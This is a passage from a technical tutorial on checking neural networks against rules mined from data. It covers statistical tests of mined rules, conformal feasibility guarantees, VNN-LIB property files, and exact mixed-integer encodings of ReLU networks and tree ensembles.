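The experiments show that the certificate gives little evidence of whether a rule is true. Jin and colleagues split each data set into parts for generating, tuning and evaluating the rules. They report a pass rate, which is the share of rules that maintain their certified accuracy on repeated samples of the evaluation data. Precision is the share of covered evaluation points whose output agrees with the rules.

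| Task | Inputs | Precision of AutoSpec's rules | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic spiral | 2 | 99.3% | 100% |
| Network throughput | 4 | 71.9% | 100% |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | 99.96% | 100% |
| Radio beam management | 4,096 | 43.2% | 100% |

On beam management, 25,550 of the 45,000 evaluation points break the rule that covers them, yet every rule passes. The split implies about 90,000 samples for generating the rules, which gives a margin of 0.41 per cent. Any box that contains less than 0.41 per cent of the points in a sample automatically passes on that sample. The pass rate is 100 per cent for both the best and the worst rules, so it doesn't distinguish between them, although Jin and colleagues take the pass rates as evidence that their guarantee is robust.

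Precision is much closer to what a practitioner needs, because it uses held-out data and counts errors only among covered inputs. On the throughput task, AutoSpec has a higher F1 score than the human-written rules (83.6 against 54.2 per cent) because its rules cover nearly every input, but its precision is lower (71.9 against 89.6 per cent). For someone choosing properties to verify, a few accurate rules may be more useful than many doubtful ones. Some of AutoSpec's errors may come from how it sets ranges for numerical outputs. It allows one standard deviation either side of the average, which excludes about a third of normally distributed values.

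Precision still averages over all the rules, so a practitioner should repeat the calculation for each rule, using fresh points inside its box and the correction for multiple tests. If a box has 200 fresh points and no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is 1.5 per cent when it is the only box tested, and just under 5 per cent when it is one of 1,000. Small boxes are the hardest to test. If a box covers 0.5 per cent of inputs, a random sample of 1,000 will include about five points inside it, and with five points and no errors the limit is 45 per cent. The practitioner then has to collect more data inside the box or drop the rule.

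### What a conformal guarantee covers

A learned constraint can also be a predictive model inside an optimisation problem. Suppose a reactor design must produce a flow of at least 50, and a model predicts the flow. The optimiser may choose a design that meets this requirement only because the prediction is wrong. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* proposes C-MICL, which guards against this by adding a safety margin based on conformal prediction.

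Conformal prediction needs a calibration set of data not used in training. For each calibration point, C-MICL divides the model's error by a second model's estimate of that error. The reactor experiment has 200 such ratios, and for a 90 per cent guarantee the method takes the 181st smallest as its multiplier q. If a new point comes from the same source, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank among the 201, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than q. When it is, the true output differs from the prediction by at most q times the estimated error.

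C-MICL accepts a design only if this whole interval meets the requirement. If q is 1.8 and the expected error is 2, the interval extends 3.6 on either side of the prediction. A design with a predicted flow of 53 fails because the true flow could be as low as 49.4, but one with a prediction of 54 passes. Both conditions are linear in the two models' outputs, so a MIP can include them if it can include the models.

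The 90 per cent probability applies to a random point, but the optimiser searches for the point it returns. The C-MICL paper therefore assumes that, both among designs that truly meet the requirement and among those that don't, the interval is as likely to contain the true output for designs the method accepts as for those it rejects. The paper concedes that this assumption could fail, but argues that some such assumption is unavoidable because the calibration data help determine which designs the optimiser may choose.

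The assumption is much stronger than it looks, because the proof applies it to designs that violate the requirement as well as to those that meet it. If the method accepts a design whose true flow is below 50, the interval cannot contain the true flow, because the whole interval lies at or above 50. The intervals for such designs are therefore always wrong, but the assumption requires them to be right at least 90 per cent of the time. It can hold only if the method never accepts such a design, in which case the 90 per cent guarantee would be unnecessary.

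A weaker guarantee holds without the assumption. If the method calibrates separately on points that violate the requirement, as the proof supposes, it accepts at most 10 per cent of random violating designs. Most of the designs it accepts can still be bad. For example, if 900 of 1,000 random designs violate the requirement, the method may accept 90 of them. If it also accepts 60 of the 100 good ones, 60 per cent of the accepted designs are bad, even before an optimiser picks among them.

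*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) makes the same objection about the optimiser's choice, and argues that the usual correction for mismatched data doesn't work here. That correction gives more weight to calibration points that resemble the new ones, and works only if the new points fall where calibration data could also occur. An optimiser tends to return points on the edge of the allowed region, where a random draw may have zero probability of landing.

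In its own tests, C-MICL nevertheless reached the 90 per cent target over 100 random cost vectors, both on the reactor and on a problem of designing palatable food baskets. A single model without the margin missed the target on both. On the reactor, the margin worsened the objective by about 7 per cent on average compared with the alternatives. But even 90 successes in 100 would only show a true rate above about 84 per cent, and in the basket problem the "true" palatability came from another neural network.

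These tests checked the decisions that the optimiser returned. A practitioner can do the same by running the optimiser on new cost vectors and having an expert or a simulator judge each answer. The arithmetic of the held-out test then applies to those answers. The tree check on Outer+EQ was a test of this kind.

Verification has a similar selection effect, because a verifier searches for inputs on which the network breaks the rule. If the rule is wrong on 0.3 per cent of inputs and the network is right on them, the network breaks the rule there, and a complete verifier can report those inputs as counterexamples. Even if the rule rarely fails on random data, most reported counterexamples may therefore come from errors in the rule rather than defects in the network.

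### Wrong labels

Labelling errors make true constraints look false. If labelling errors break the rule "dog requires animal" in 1 per cent of photos, a test on 1,000 photos will show about ten violations even though the rule is true. A practitioner should check the violations by hand before discarding the rule, which is usually quick because there are few of them. If every violation is a labelling mistake, the rule can be kept.

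Equality mining has to handle data errors before the testing stage, because one wrong grid removes true equalities from the null space. One remedy is to mine from random subsets of the data. If one Sudoku grid in 1,000 contains an error, a subset of 1,000 grids has a 37 per cent chance of being error-free, so a handful of subsets will probably include an error-free one. The other 8,000 grids can then test the equalities mined from each subset. A true equality should fail on only about one grid in 1,000. A false equality may fail much more often, and inspecting the violations can settle close cases.

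Consistent labeling errors are more dangerous than random ones. If annotators label only the most prominent pet in each photo, no photo in the training or test data will be labeled both "dog" and "cat", so the rule "dog and cat exclude each other" will pass any test on those labels. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce spurious rules and suggest keeping only rules that score well in evaluation. That removes rules based on random errors, but it keeps rules based on a bias that the evaluation labels share.

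### Data from somewhere else

All these limits assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. If all the test photos come from an animal shelter that photographs each animal alone, a limit of 0.3 per cent for "dog and cat exclude each other" would be correct for the shelter's photos but useless for family photos. Jin and colleagues list this as a limitation of AutoSpec, whose certificates may no longer hold when the real inputs differ from the training data.

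If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test data, the failure rate is at most ten times as high, so a limit of 0.3 per cent becomes 3 per cent. But no such factor exists for inputs that never occur in the test data, such as photos with two pets.

Repeated cases weaken a test even when the source stays the same. If 1,000 photos consist of 20 nearly identical pictures of each of 50 dogs, they may provide little more evidence than 50 photos. The limit is then about 6 per cent, not 0.3 per cent. All the pictures of one dog should go into the same part of the data, or the test set will contain near copies of the training photos.

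To test a rule meant to hold without exception, searching for exceptions is more useful than drawing a larger random sample. Someone who doubts the rule about dogs and cats can look for a photo of both, and a single one refutes it. Another method is to change a valid answer in a way that an expert knows keeps it valid. However many more tables came from the program that generated Simonis's block designs, they would have satisfied the false ordering rules, but swapping two different rows of one valid design would have refuted the rule about row order.

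## Stating a mined constraint as a property of a model

To check a model against a mined constraint, a practitioner first has to state the constraint as a property of the model. That means choosing an input region and an output condition, and deciding whether to check the network alone or with its decoder.

### The input region

For a rule about all photos, such as "dog requires animal", the largest input region contains every possible setting of the pixels, and nearly all of those look like static. Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that a network will never encounter. Nobody has a precise mathematical definition of a realistic photo, so verification usually covers a small region around each of many known inputs instead. A tagger proven to obey the rule in the regions around 1,000 photos may still break it on a photo outside them.

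Another way to narrow the region is to use an image generator. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that puts a generator in front of a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. The verifier searches over four numbers instead of thousands of pixels: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The proof covers the images the generator can produce, which may differ from what a camera would record. When a network has few inputs, the region can be their whole range. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes control tasks with two to six dimensions in which a safety property must hold for every state within fixed bounds.

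Mined constraints can also describe the inputs. Suppose a form stores a customer's country in one column per country, with a 1 in the right column and 0 elsewhere. A box around one customer's data would include inputs with a 1 in two country columns. Null-space mining finds that the columns add up to 1, and adding this equality to the box excludes those inputs. But an error in a mined constraint has a different effect on the input side of a property than on the output side.

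| Error | Constraint on inputs | Constraint on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| False constraint | Real inputs drop out of the region, so the proof doesn't cover them | The network has to meet a wrong standard |
| Missing constraint | The verifier may report counterexamples that can't occur | Real violations can pass |

A false input constraint can go unnoticed because, unlike a false output constraint, it doesn't produce counterexamples that expose it. If all the training photos were taken in daylight, mining might produce a lower limit on brightness. A tagger that labels dogs at night "dog" but not "animal" could then pass, because the limit excludes night photos. It is safest to use a mined input constraint only when someone can explain why it must hold, as with the country columns. Leaving out a true constraint makes the check harder but doesn't exclude any inputs from the proof.

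Many verifiers work best with boxes, such as those that Jin and colleagues mine, but a mined equality doesn't describe a box. A practitioner can sometimes build it into the network instead. If x₁ + x₂ = 1 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, a new first layer can compute x₁ = z and x₂ = 1 − z, and the region becomes the interval from 0 to 1 for z. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) handles linear constraints in power systems by dualisation, which moves them into the objective. Let g(x) be the safety margin and a·x = c the constraint. For any number λ, the minimum of

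g(x) + λ(a·x − c)

over the whole box is no higher than the minimum of g over the inputs that satisfy the constraint, because the added term is zero for those inputs. If some λ makes the minimum positive, the property holds.

### Describing the counterexamples

Verifiers usually read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. The VNN-LIB file describes counterexamples to the property. The verifier searches for an input that fits this description, and if none exists, the property holds. The user therefore has to negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out.

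The tagger must obey all three of its rules, so a counterexample breaks the first rule, the second or the third. Breaking a rule takes two conditions together, such as "dog" on and "animal" off. Suppose the tagger assigns a label when its output exceeds 0.5, and Y[0], Y[1] and Y[2] are the outputs for animal, dog and cat. The output part of the file is then:

```
(assert (or (and (> Y[1] 0.5) (<= Y[0] 0.5))
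            (and (> Y[2] 0.5) (<= Y[0] 0.5))
            (and (> Y[1] 0.5) (> Y[2] 0.5))))
```

All competition files have this form, an "or" of several "ands". Ladner and colleagues also allow it for inputs, so one file can cover several boxes.

Negation turns the "and" between the rules into an "or", which is easy to forget. If the "and" stays, the description fits only outputs that break all three rules at once, namely the labels 011, so a tagger that labelled every photo "dog" without "animal" would pass. A practitioner can catch this mistake by running the verifier on a tiny network that always outputs 0, 1 and 0, and checking that it reports a counterexample. The same test is worth running for every other forbidden combination.

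One tool in the 2026 competition could not read strict inequalities, so "more than 0.5" may have to be written as "at least 0.5". This is safe for proofs because it only adds possible counterexamples, but a counterexample with an output of exactly 0.5 may not be genuine.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a much more expressive version of the format. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain that the first version had no formal grammar, so tools adopted incompatible variants. The first version also assumed a single network with one input and one output. Version 2.0 can refer to several copies of a network and to hidden neurons, which are needed to state properties based on activation patterns. With two copies, a user can state a rule that compares two inputs, such as "a higher demand never lowers the predicted price". In the 2026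 competition, every benchmark in the main track came in both versions, and tools used the old version when they didn't support a construct in the new one.

The new format also requires the user to declare a number type. If the type is "real", the verifier may treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, even though the deployed network rounds at every step. Roy and colleagues describe this as explicitly permitting an analysis that may be unsound.

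### Linear constraints as an extra layer

Some networks output quantities instead of labels, such as how much each power plant should produce. A mined constraint Ay ≤ b then applies directly to the output f(x). The practitioner adds a final affine layer, meaning one that computes weighted sums plus constants:

z = A·f(x) − b.

Each entry of z is the amount by which the output exceeds one limit, so a counterexample is any input that makes at least one entry positive. If the network's last layer computes Wh + c from the hidden values h, the added layer can merge with it into a single layer with weights AW and constants Ac − b, so the network need not become deeper.

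The extra layer can also make a proof easier. Take a toy network with one input x and the outputs

dog = ReLU(x) and animal = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 0.1.

When x is between 0 and 1, dog is between 0 and 1 and animal is between 0.4 and 1.4. From these two ranges alone, dog could exceed animal by up to 0.6. But both ReLUs are active, so a layer that computes dog − animal gives x − (x + 0.4), which is −0.4 for every x. A verifier that bounds this difference directly proves that dog never exceeds animal in this region.

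Sources disagree on whether the older format, VNN-LIB 1.0, needs such a layer. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic, while Roy and colleagues write that both versions offer the same arithmetic operations. The older version had no formal grammar, so support for linear arithmetic probably depended on the tool, a problem the extra layer avoids.

The taxiing benchmark checks whether the controller stays within a margin of a linear approximation. This condition involves inputs as well as outputs, so the benchmark adds a skip connection, which copies the inputs past the other layers, followed by a linear layer. A practitioner can state a mined link between inputs and outputs in the same way. The technique also works for a linear constraint on the inputs alone, where a counterexample is a set of inputs that satisfies the constraint but produces an output that breaks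 the rule.

With many constraints, a few more layers can reduce z to its largest entry, because max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p). *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* uses ReLU layers to compute the exact worst violation across a set of constraints, so the verifier can check all the lines of a power grid in a single run. However, the added ReLUs may be unstable.

A mined equality needs a tolerance, since a continuous output almost never satisfies a·y = c exactly. The property becomes −ε ≤ a·y − c ≤ ε, and someone who knows the application has to choose ε.

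Adding layers also makes the verified file differ from the deployed one. Roy and colleagues raise the same drawback about merging several networks into one. Running both files on a few thousand inputs and comparing the outputs will catch most editing mistakes.

### Power-flow constraints inside the network

The benchmark ml4acopf moves more complicated constraints into the network. The first part of each network takes the demand for power across a grid and predicts the solution an optimiser would find for AC power flow, the problem of running the grid cheaply within its physical limits. This part uses only weighted sums and ReLUs. The second part computes how far the prediction violates each constraint, so the property file only has to describe violations above a tolerance.

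The benchmark checks four kinds of constraint:

- the power at each node must balance the flows in the lines connected to it;
- the flow on each line must stay within its limits;
- each generator's output must stay within its limits;
- each voltage must stay within its limits.

Computing the violations takes squares, sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the benchmark does this calculation inside the network. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB doesn't have them either, since its only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication. Putting the calculation inside the network restricts the choice of verifier, because a tool that supports only ReLUs cannot process the second part. For mined linear constraints, the second part would be just an affine layer.

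Ladner and colleagues list 69 benchmark instances, on networks with 22 to 402 inputs. Each region surrounds a demand profile known to have a feasible solution. The benchmark's creators adjusted the size of the region and the tolerance according to whether a simple gradient search could easily find a counterexample. This makes the benchmark suitably hard, but a proof shows only that the violation stays below a tolerance chosen for difficulty, which may be more than a grid operator could accept. In practice, the tolerance should be based on the application's requirements and set before anyone runs a verifier.

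Training affects whether such properties can be checked. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) studies grids with 57 to 793 nodes and adds a penalty for worst-case violations during training. The penalty greatly reduced verified violations. Without it, the bounds on generator power became so loose that checking those constraints after training was impractical.

### Labels and scores

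For a tagger, the mined inequalities apply to zeros and ones, while the network outputs continuous numbers. Applying the inequalities directly to those numbers can give a proof that means nothing. Suppose the tagger outputs 0.4 for animal, 0.6 for dog and 0 for cat, so that its labels are 010. The three inequalities mined earlier from solved examples all hold for these outputs:

| Mined inequality | Value for the outputs 0.4, 0.6, 0 | Value for the labels 010 |
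|---|---|---|
| −animal + 3·dog − 2·cat ≤ 2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| −animal − 2·dog + 3·cat ≤ 2 | −1.6 | −2 |
| animal + 2·dog + 1.5·cat ≤ 3 | 1.6 | 2 |

The labels violate the first inequality, even though the outputs satisfy it by a wide margin. A verifier could prove all three inequalities for the outputs over a region where the tagger labels every photo "dog" but not "animal".

Different inequalities with the same feasible set therefore become different properties when applied to scores. Outputs of 0.7 for animal, 0.4 for dog and 0.4 for cat violate the compact inequality dog + cat ≤ animal, although their labels, 100, are allowed. If outputs can be negative, 0.4, 0.6 and −0.3 in the same order satisfy it, although their labels, 010, are forbidden.

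The hand-written form, "dog's score never exceeds animal's", is sufficient for the label rule, because whenever dog is above 0.5, animal must be too. But it isn't necessary. When x ranges from −1 to 1, the toy network assigns the label "dog" only if x exceeds 0.5, and animal is then above 0.9, so the label rule always holds. The score condition still fails at x = −1, where dog is 0 and animal is −0.1. A verifier would report this input as a counterexample even though the network assigns it neither label.

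The score condition is equivalent to requiring the label rule at every threshold, because if the dog score exceeds the animal score, a threshold between them would produce the label "dog" without "animal". The score condition is the right property to verify if someone may change the threshold after the check. If the threshold is fixed, it is better to verify the labels themselves, as the VNN-LIB example does.

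Constraints on mined pair variables are easy to write this way. An equality such as h(animal=0, dog=1) = 0 forbids one combination of two labels, so it becomes a single "and" with two conditions. Rules that count labels are much harder. For example, a spanning tree on seven nodes must have exactly six of the 21 possible edges, so a counterexample has at least seven edges switched on or at least 16 switched off. There are 116,280 ways to choose seven edges and 20,349 ways to choose 16, so the "or" would need 136,629 parts.

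A step function at the end of the network, which outputs 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise, avoids this list. An affine layer can follow it, and any mined inequality is then usable in the form the algorithm produced, because it again applies to zeros and ones. Only some verifiers support steps. Networks in the competition's traffic-sign benchmark contain sign functions, which are steps between −1 and 1. A MIP can represent each label with a 0-or-1 variable.

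### Checking a network with its decoder

A network with its decoder satisfies the mined constraints by construction, whether or not they are true, so only the quality of its answers remains to be verified. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) draws a similar distinction for models that imitate an optimiser, whose solutions must be both feasible and good.

A verifier can check stability, which is one aspect of quality. If a photo decodes to 110, every slightly altered version should too. For a small feasible set, this is an ordinary property. An affine layer computes one total for each feasible answer, which for the tagger are 0, animal, animal + dog and animal + cat. The answer is stable if animal + dog stays the largest total throughout the region of altered photos. Spanning trees on ten nodes would need 100 million totals, so larger problems require another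 method.

The following test bounds each score separately and then solves one ILP. We derived the test ourselves, and an equivalent may already have been published.

Let y* be the answer for the original photo, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be guaranteed lower and upper bounds on score i over the region, which bound propagation can supply. For a rival answer y, the lead of y* is w·y* − w·y. Labels that both answers include cancel out. A label that only y* includes adds its score to the lead, which is at least lᵢ. A label that only y includes subtracts its score, which is at most uᵢ. We can therefore define a pessimistic score vector v with vᵢ = lᵢ for the labels in y* and vᵢ = uᵢ for the others. For every rival and every input in the region,

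w·y* − w·y ≥ v·y* − v·y.

The strongest rival is the feasible answer other than y* with the highest total under v. Finding it takes the decoder's own ILP with v as the scores and one more inequality, which requires y to differ from y* in at least one label:

Σ (1 − yᵢ) over the labels in y* + Σ yᵢ over the other labels ≥ 1.

If the highest total of any rival is less than v·y*, the decoded answer is the same for the whole region. Even if the solver runs out of time, its upper bound on that total is valid and may be low enough to prove this.

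Suppose that, with 0.5 subtracted from the outputs as before, the animal score stays between −0.1 and 0.4, the dog score between 0.3 and 0.5, and the cat score between −0.4 and −0.1. The original answer is 110, so v = (−0.1, 0.3, −0.1) and the total for 110 is −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2.

| Rival | Allowed? | Total under v | Guaranteed lead of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | 0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | yes | −0.1 | 0.3 |
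| 101 | yes | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 010 | no | 0.3 | none |

Every other allowed answer scores at least 0.2 lower than 110, so the decoded answer cannot change. Without the decoder, these bounds do not rule out a change from 110 to 010, because the animal score may fall below zero while the dog score stays positive.

The answer may still be stable if the test fails, because the vector v combines the worst value of every score, and the scores may never take those values together. For example, let the animal score be t, the dog score 0.2 − t and the cat score −1, with t between −0.4 and 0.1. The animal and dog scores always add up to 0.2, and 110 always wins. But their separate lower bounds are −0.4 and 0.1. These give 110 a total of −0.3, so 000 appears to beat it.

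The practitioner can fix this by checking the suspicious rival, 000, directly. An extra output computes animal + dog, which is the lead of 110 over 000, and a verifier can prove that this lead is always 0.2. The practitioner then excludes 000 from the ILP and solves it again. The answer is stable because the remaining rivals, 100 and 101, total −0.4 and −1.4, both below −0.3.

Passing the test is not evidence that the mined constraints are true, because each added constraint, true or false, removes possible rivals and so makes the test easier to pass.

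## Checking the property exactly with mixed-integer programming

To check the property exactly, we encode the network as the constraints of a MIP and minimise the safety margin over the input region. The weighted sums between layers are linear, so only the ReLUs need a special encoding.

### One ReLU as four inequalities

Let s be a ReLU's input and z its output, and suppose that s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode the neuron with one 0-or-1 variable a and four inequalities:

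z ≥ 0
z ≥ s
z ≤ u·a
z ≤ s − l(1 − a).

If a is 0, the third inequality forces z to be 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth together make z equal to s, and the first then requires s ≥ 0. The variable a therefore indicates which side of zero s is on.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that these inequalities describe the ReLU exactly, provided that l and u are valid. An invalid bound makes the verifier unsound. If s can reach 1 but the program uses u = 0.5, the inequalities have no solution for any s above 0.5, so the program omits those inputs and any counterexamples among them.

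A stable neuron needs no binary variable. If l is at least 0, the program sets z = s, and if u is at most 0, it sets z = 0.

### A network with two neurons

Take the toy network used earlier to compare scores with labels, but add 0.2 to the animal score instead of subtracting 0.1:

dog = ReLU(x) and animal = ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.2, with x between −1 and 1.

The property is animal − dog ≥ 0. Both neurons are unstable, since x runs from −1 to 1 and x + 0.5 runs from −0.5 to 1.5. Let d be the output of the first ReLU and h the output of the second. The program is:

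minimise h + 0.2 − d
subject to −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
d ≥ 0, d ≥ x, d ≤ a, d ≤ x + 1 − a
h ≥ 0, h ≥ x + 0.5, h ≤ 1.5b, h ≤ x + 1 − 0.5b
a and b each 0 or 1.

The solver starts with the relaxation, in which a and b can take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxation's minimum is −0.05, at x = −0.5 with a = 0.25, d = 0.25 and h = 0. This neither proves nor disproves the property, because the real network's dog score at x = −0.5 is 0, not 0.25. The real margin there is 0.2, so the true minimum is between −0.05 and 0.2.

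The solver then splits on a. With a = 0, d is 0 and x is at most 0, so the margin is h + 0.2, which is at least 0.2. With a = 1, d equals x and x is at least 0, so the margin is at least (x + 0.5) + 0.2 − x = 0.7. The true minimum is therefore 0.2, and the property holds for every x in the region.

If 0.2 is changed back to the original −0.1, the property is false, and the solver returns a counterexample such as x = −0.75, where the margin is −0.1.

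The solver can generally stop before it finds the exact minimum. As it runs, it keeps a lower bound on the minimum and the smallest margin found so far at a real input. It can stop once the lower bound reaches zero, which proves the property, or once it finds a real input with a negative margin, which disproves it.

The label rule is easier to prove here than the score condition. A counterexample would need a dog score of at least 0.5 and an animal score of at most 0.5. Adding these two conditions to the relaxation makes it infeasible, since the first requires x ≥ 0 and the second requires x ≤ −0.2. The solver can therefore prove the label rule without splitting.

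Checking another mined constraint on the same region requires changing only the objective or the output conditions. The bounds l and u depend only on the network and the region, so they can be computed once and reused for every constraint.

### Why tight bounds matter

When a can be a fraction, the four inequalities let z rise as far as the straight line from 0 at s = l to u at s = u. Widening the bounds raises this line at s = 0, where the true output is 0. For example, bounds of −10 and 10 on both neurons of the toy network are valid and leave the exact minimum at 0.2, but they lower the relaxed minimum from −0.05 to −4.55. On a large network, a solver that starts so far below zero may need many more splits. *FOMTools* (2026), which applies the same encoding to optimisation algorithms, also states that loose bounds lead to weak relaxations and slow solves.

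The cheapest way to find l and u is interval arithmetic, which computes the lowest and highest value of each weighted sum as if its inputs varied independently. According to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), the resulting bounds typically grow exponentially with depth, because the method ignores links between neurons. For example, let x lie between −1 and 1, and let a second-layer neuron have the input

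1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Each of the two ReLUs can reach 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5 and the neuron appears unstable. But the two ReLUs are never positive together, so the true range is 0.5 to 1.5. The neuron is therefore always active and needs no binary variable.

Optimisation-based bound tightening can discover this. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes the method as minimising and maximising each neuron's input, usually over the relaxed problem to save time. In the example, the relaxation caps the two ReLUs at (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These sum to 1, so the neuron's input is at least 0.5. The method requires solving two linear programs per neuron, which *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) says scales badly to deep and large networks.

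Even with the best possible l and u, the four inequalities can be loose, because they use only the range of s and not the variables that make it up. Take ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows 0.5. Adding z ≤ x₁ and z ≤ x₂ closes this gap. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) gives a formulation with all the inequalities of this kind. It still needs only one binary variable per neuron, but the number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A solver can start without them and add the ones its current solution violates.

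### The solver that made exact checks practical

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (preprint 2017, ICLR 2019) checked whether small changes to an image could alter a classifier's answer. Most of their tests on MNIST digits, which had pixel values from 0 to 1, allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1. They limited the solver to 1,200 seconds per image.

| MNIST network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable on average | Mean time per image | Images with a counterexample |
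|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Provable bound (linear) | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| Large convolutional | Provable bound (linear) | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
| Small convolutional | Attack examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| Two layers of 200 | Attack examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 9.74% |
| One layer of 500 | Provable bound (semidefinite) | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |

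A range means the solver ran out of time on some images. The network with 48,064 ReLUs was faster to check than the one with 500, because nearly all its neurons were stable around each image. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one trained on attack examples had more than four times as many unstable neurons and took 39 times as long to check.

The largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the solver timed out on only 0.31 per cent of the images. But this network misclassified 73 per cent of the unaltered test images, so the result shows that the solver can handle a large robustly trained network but leaves open whether it can handle a large accurate one.

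To find out what made their solver fast, Tjeng and colleagues removed one feature at a time and repeated the test on the first network in the table.

| Version | Mean time per image | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Full solver | 3.5 s | 0% |
| Linear programs from the start, with no interval arithmetic first | 7.8 s | 0% |
| Bounds computed for all possible images, not just the region | 58 s | 0.5% |
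| One symmetric limit in place of l and u | 4,598 s | 3% |

The full solver computes bounds by interval arithmetic first and turns to linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still unclear. This saves time without weakening the encoding, since tighter bounds on a neuron already known to be stable add nothing. (The 58 seconds leave out about an hour spent computing bounds that every image can share.)

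The symmetric limit replaces both −l and u with the larger of the two, as three of the four earlier MIP verifiers did. If a neuron's input runs from −0.1 to 10, separate bounds let the relaxed output reach about 0.1 at an input of 0, while a single limit of 10 lets it reach 5. Most of the extra time went into computing bounds, probably because the linear programs for later layers rely on the encoding of earlier ones.

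An exact check also shows how often an attack misses a counterexample. On a network trained to resist pixel changes of up to 0.4, a strong gradient-based attack found counterexamples for 39.2 per cent of the test images, while the solver found them for 49.0 per cent.

### Fewer binary variables

In the two-neuron program, the variable b is unnecessary. The objective pushes h down, and the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x + 0.5 stop it at exactly the right value. The dog neuron does need its binary variable a, because the objective pushes d up and only a keeps it from rising too far.

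Xu and colleagues build their encoding, SART, on this difference. They write a ReLU as (s + |s|)/2. When the solver minimises an expression, |s| needs a binary variable only if its weight is negative, and ordinary linear constraints suffice if the weight is positive. When the solver maximises, the reverse holds. Computing both a lower and an upper bound therefore takes half as many binary variables in total. For a single minimisation, the saving depends on how many unstable neurons have positive weights.

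The saving applies only to the last hidden layer, because the outputs of earlier layers appear in constraints rather than in the objective. Xu and colleagues claim that no encoding can use fewer binary variables unless P = NP or the verifier gives up completeness, but this can't be true of every network. If all the weights after the first hidden layer are positive, raising any neuron's output can only raise the margin. The minimisation then pushes every neuron down to its true value, so the program needs no binary variables in any layer.

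Xu and colleagues tested the SART encoding on ten small fully connected networks, with 100 images each and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. SART settled one to six more images per network than the standard encoding, and its average time on the images it settled was 10 to 34 per cent lower. On seven hard cases with a limit of 20,000 seconds, it was 1.3 to 2.6 times as fast. The standard encoding printed in their paper uses the symmetric bound that Tjeng and colleagues found very slow. If their experiments used it too, the gain over an encoding with separate bounds could be different.

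To extend the benefit to earlier layers, Xu and colleagues built LayerABS, a verifier that works in three stages. It first relaxes every neuron, which needs no binary variables. If that fails, it encodes the last two layers exactly and relaxes the rest. If that also fails, it encodes the whole network exactly. The table gives the number of timeouts per 100 images for six MNIST networks. MIPVerify is the tool by Tjeng and colleagues.

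| Layers × neurons | MIPVerify | LayerABS, standard encoding | LayerABS, SART encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×50 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| 5×80 | 30 | 18 | 17 |
| 6×100 | 34 | 17 | 17 |
| 9×100 | 33 | 17 | 16 |
| 10×80 | 23 | 12 | 10 |
| 9×200 | 47 | 26 | 25 |

Across the six networks, timeouts fell by 89, from 187 to 98. The stages account for 82 of these and the new encoding for only seven. For someone who already has a MIP verifier, trying a partial encoding first looks more valuable than changing the encoding of each neuron.

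*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) gives binary variables only to the few individual ReLUs that seem to matter most for the current solution, rather than to whole layers, and relaxes the others. It uses about a sixth as many binary variables as earlier attempts at the same accuracy. After a quick first pass with another verifier, it left 8 to 15 per cent of instances undecided, on networks with up to 2 million parameters. Its proofs are still sound, but an undecided instance would need the full encoding.

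### Exact checks of tree ensembles

Many models for tabular data are sums of decision trees, which can be encoded exactly without l or u. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) uses a 0-or-1 variable for each test in the trees, such as "groundwater is less than 2.5 metres deep", and a variable between 0 and 1 for each leaf. The leaf variables of a tree add up to 1, and a leaf's variable can be positive only if every test on its path has the result that leads to that leaf. Tests on the same feature also have to agree, so a depth below 2.5 metres implies a depth below 5. The model's output is a weighted sum of the leaf variables. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* uses binary variables for the leaves instead of the tests.

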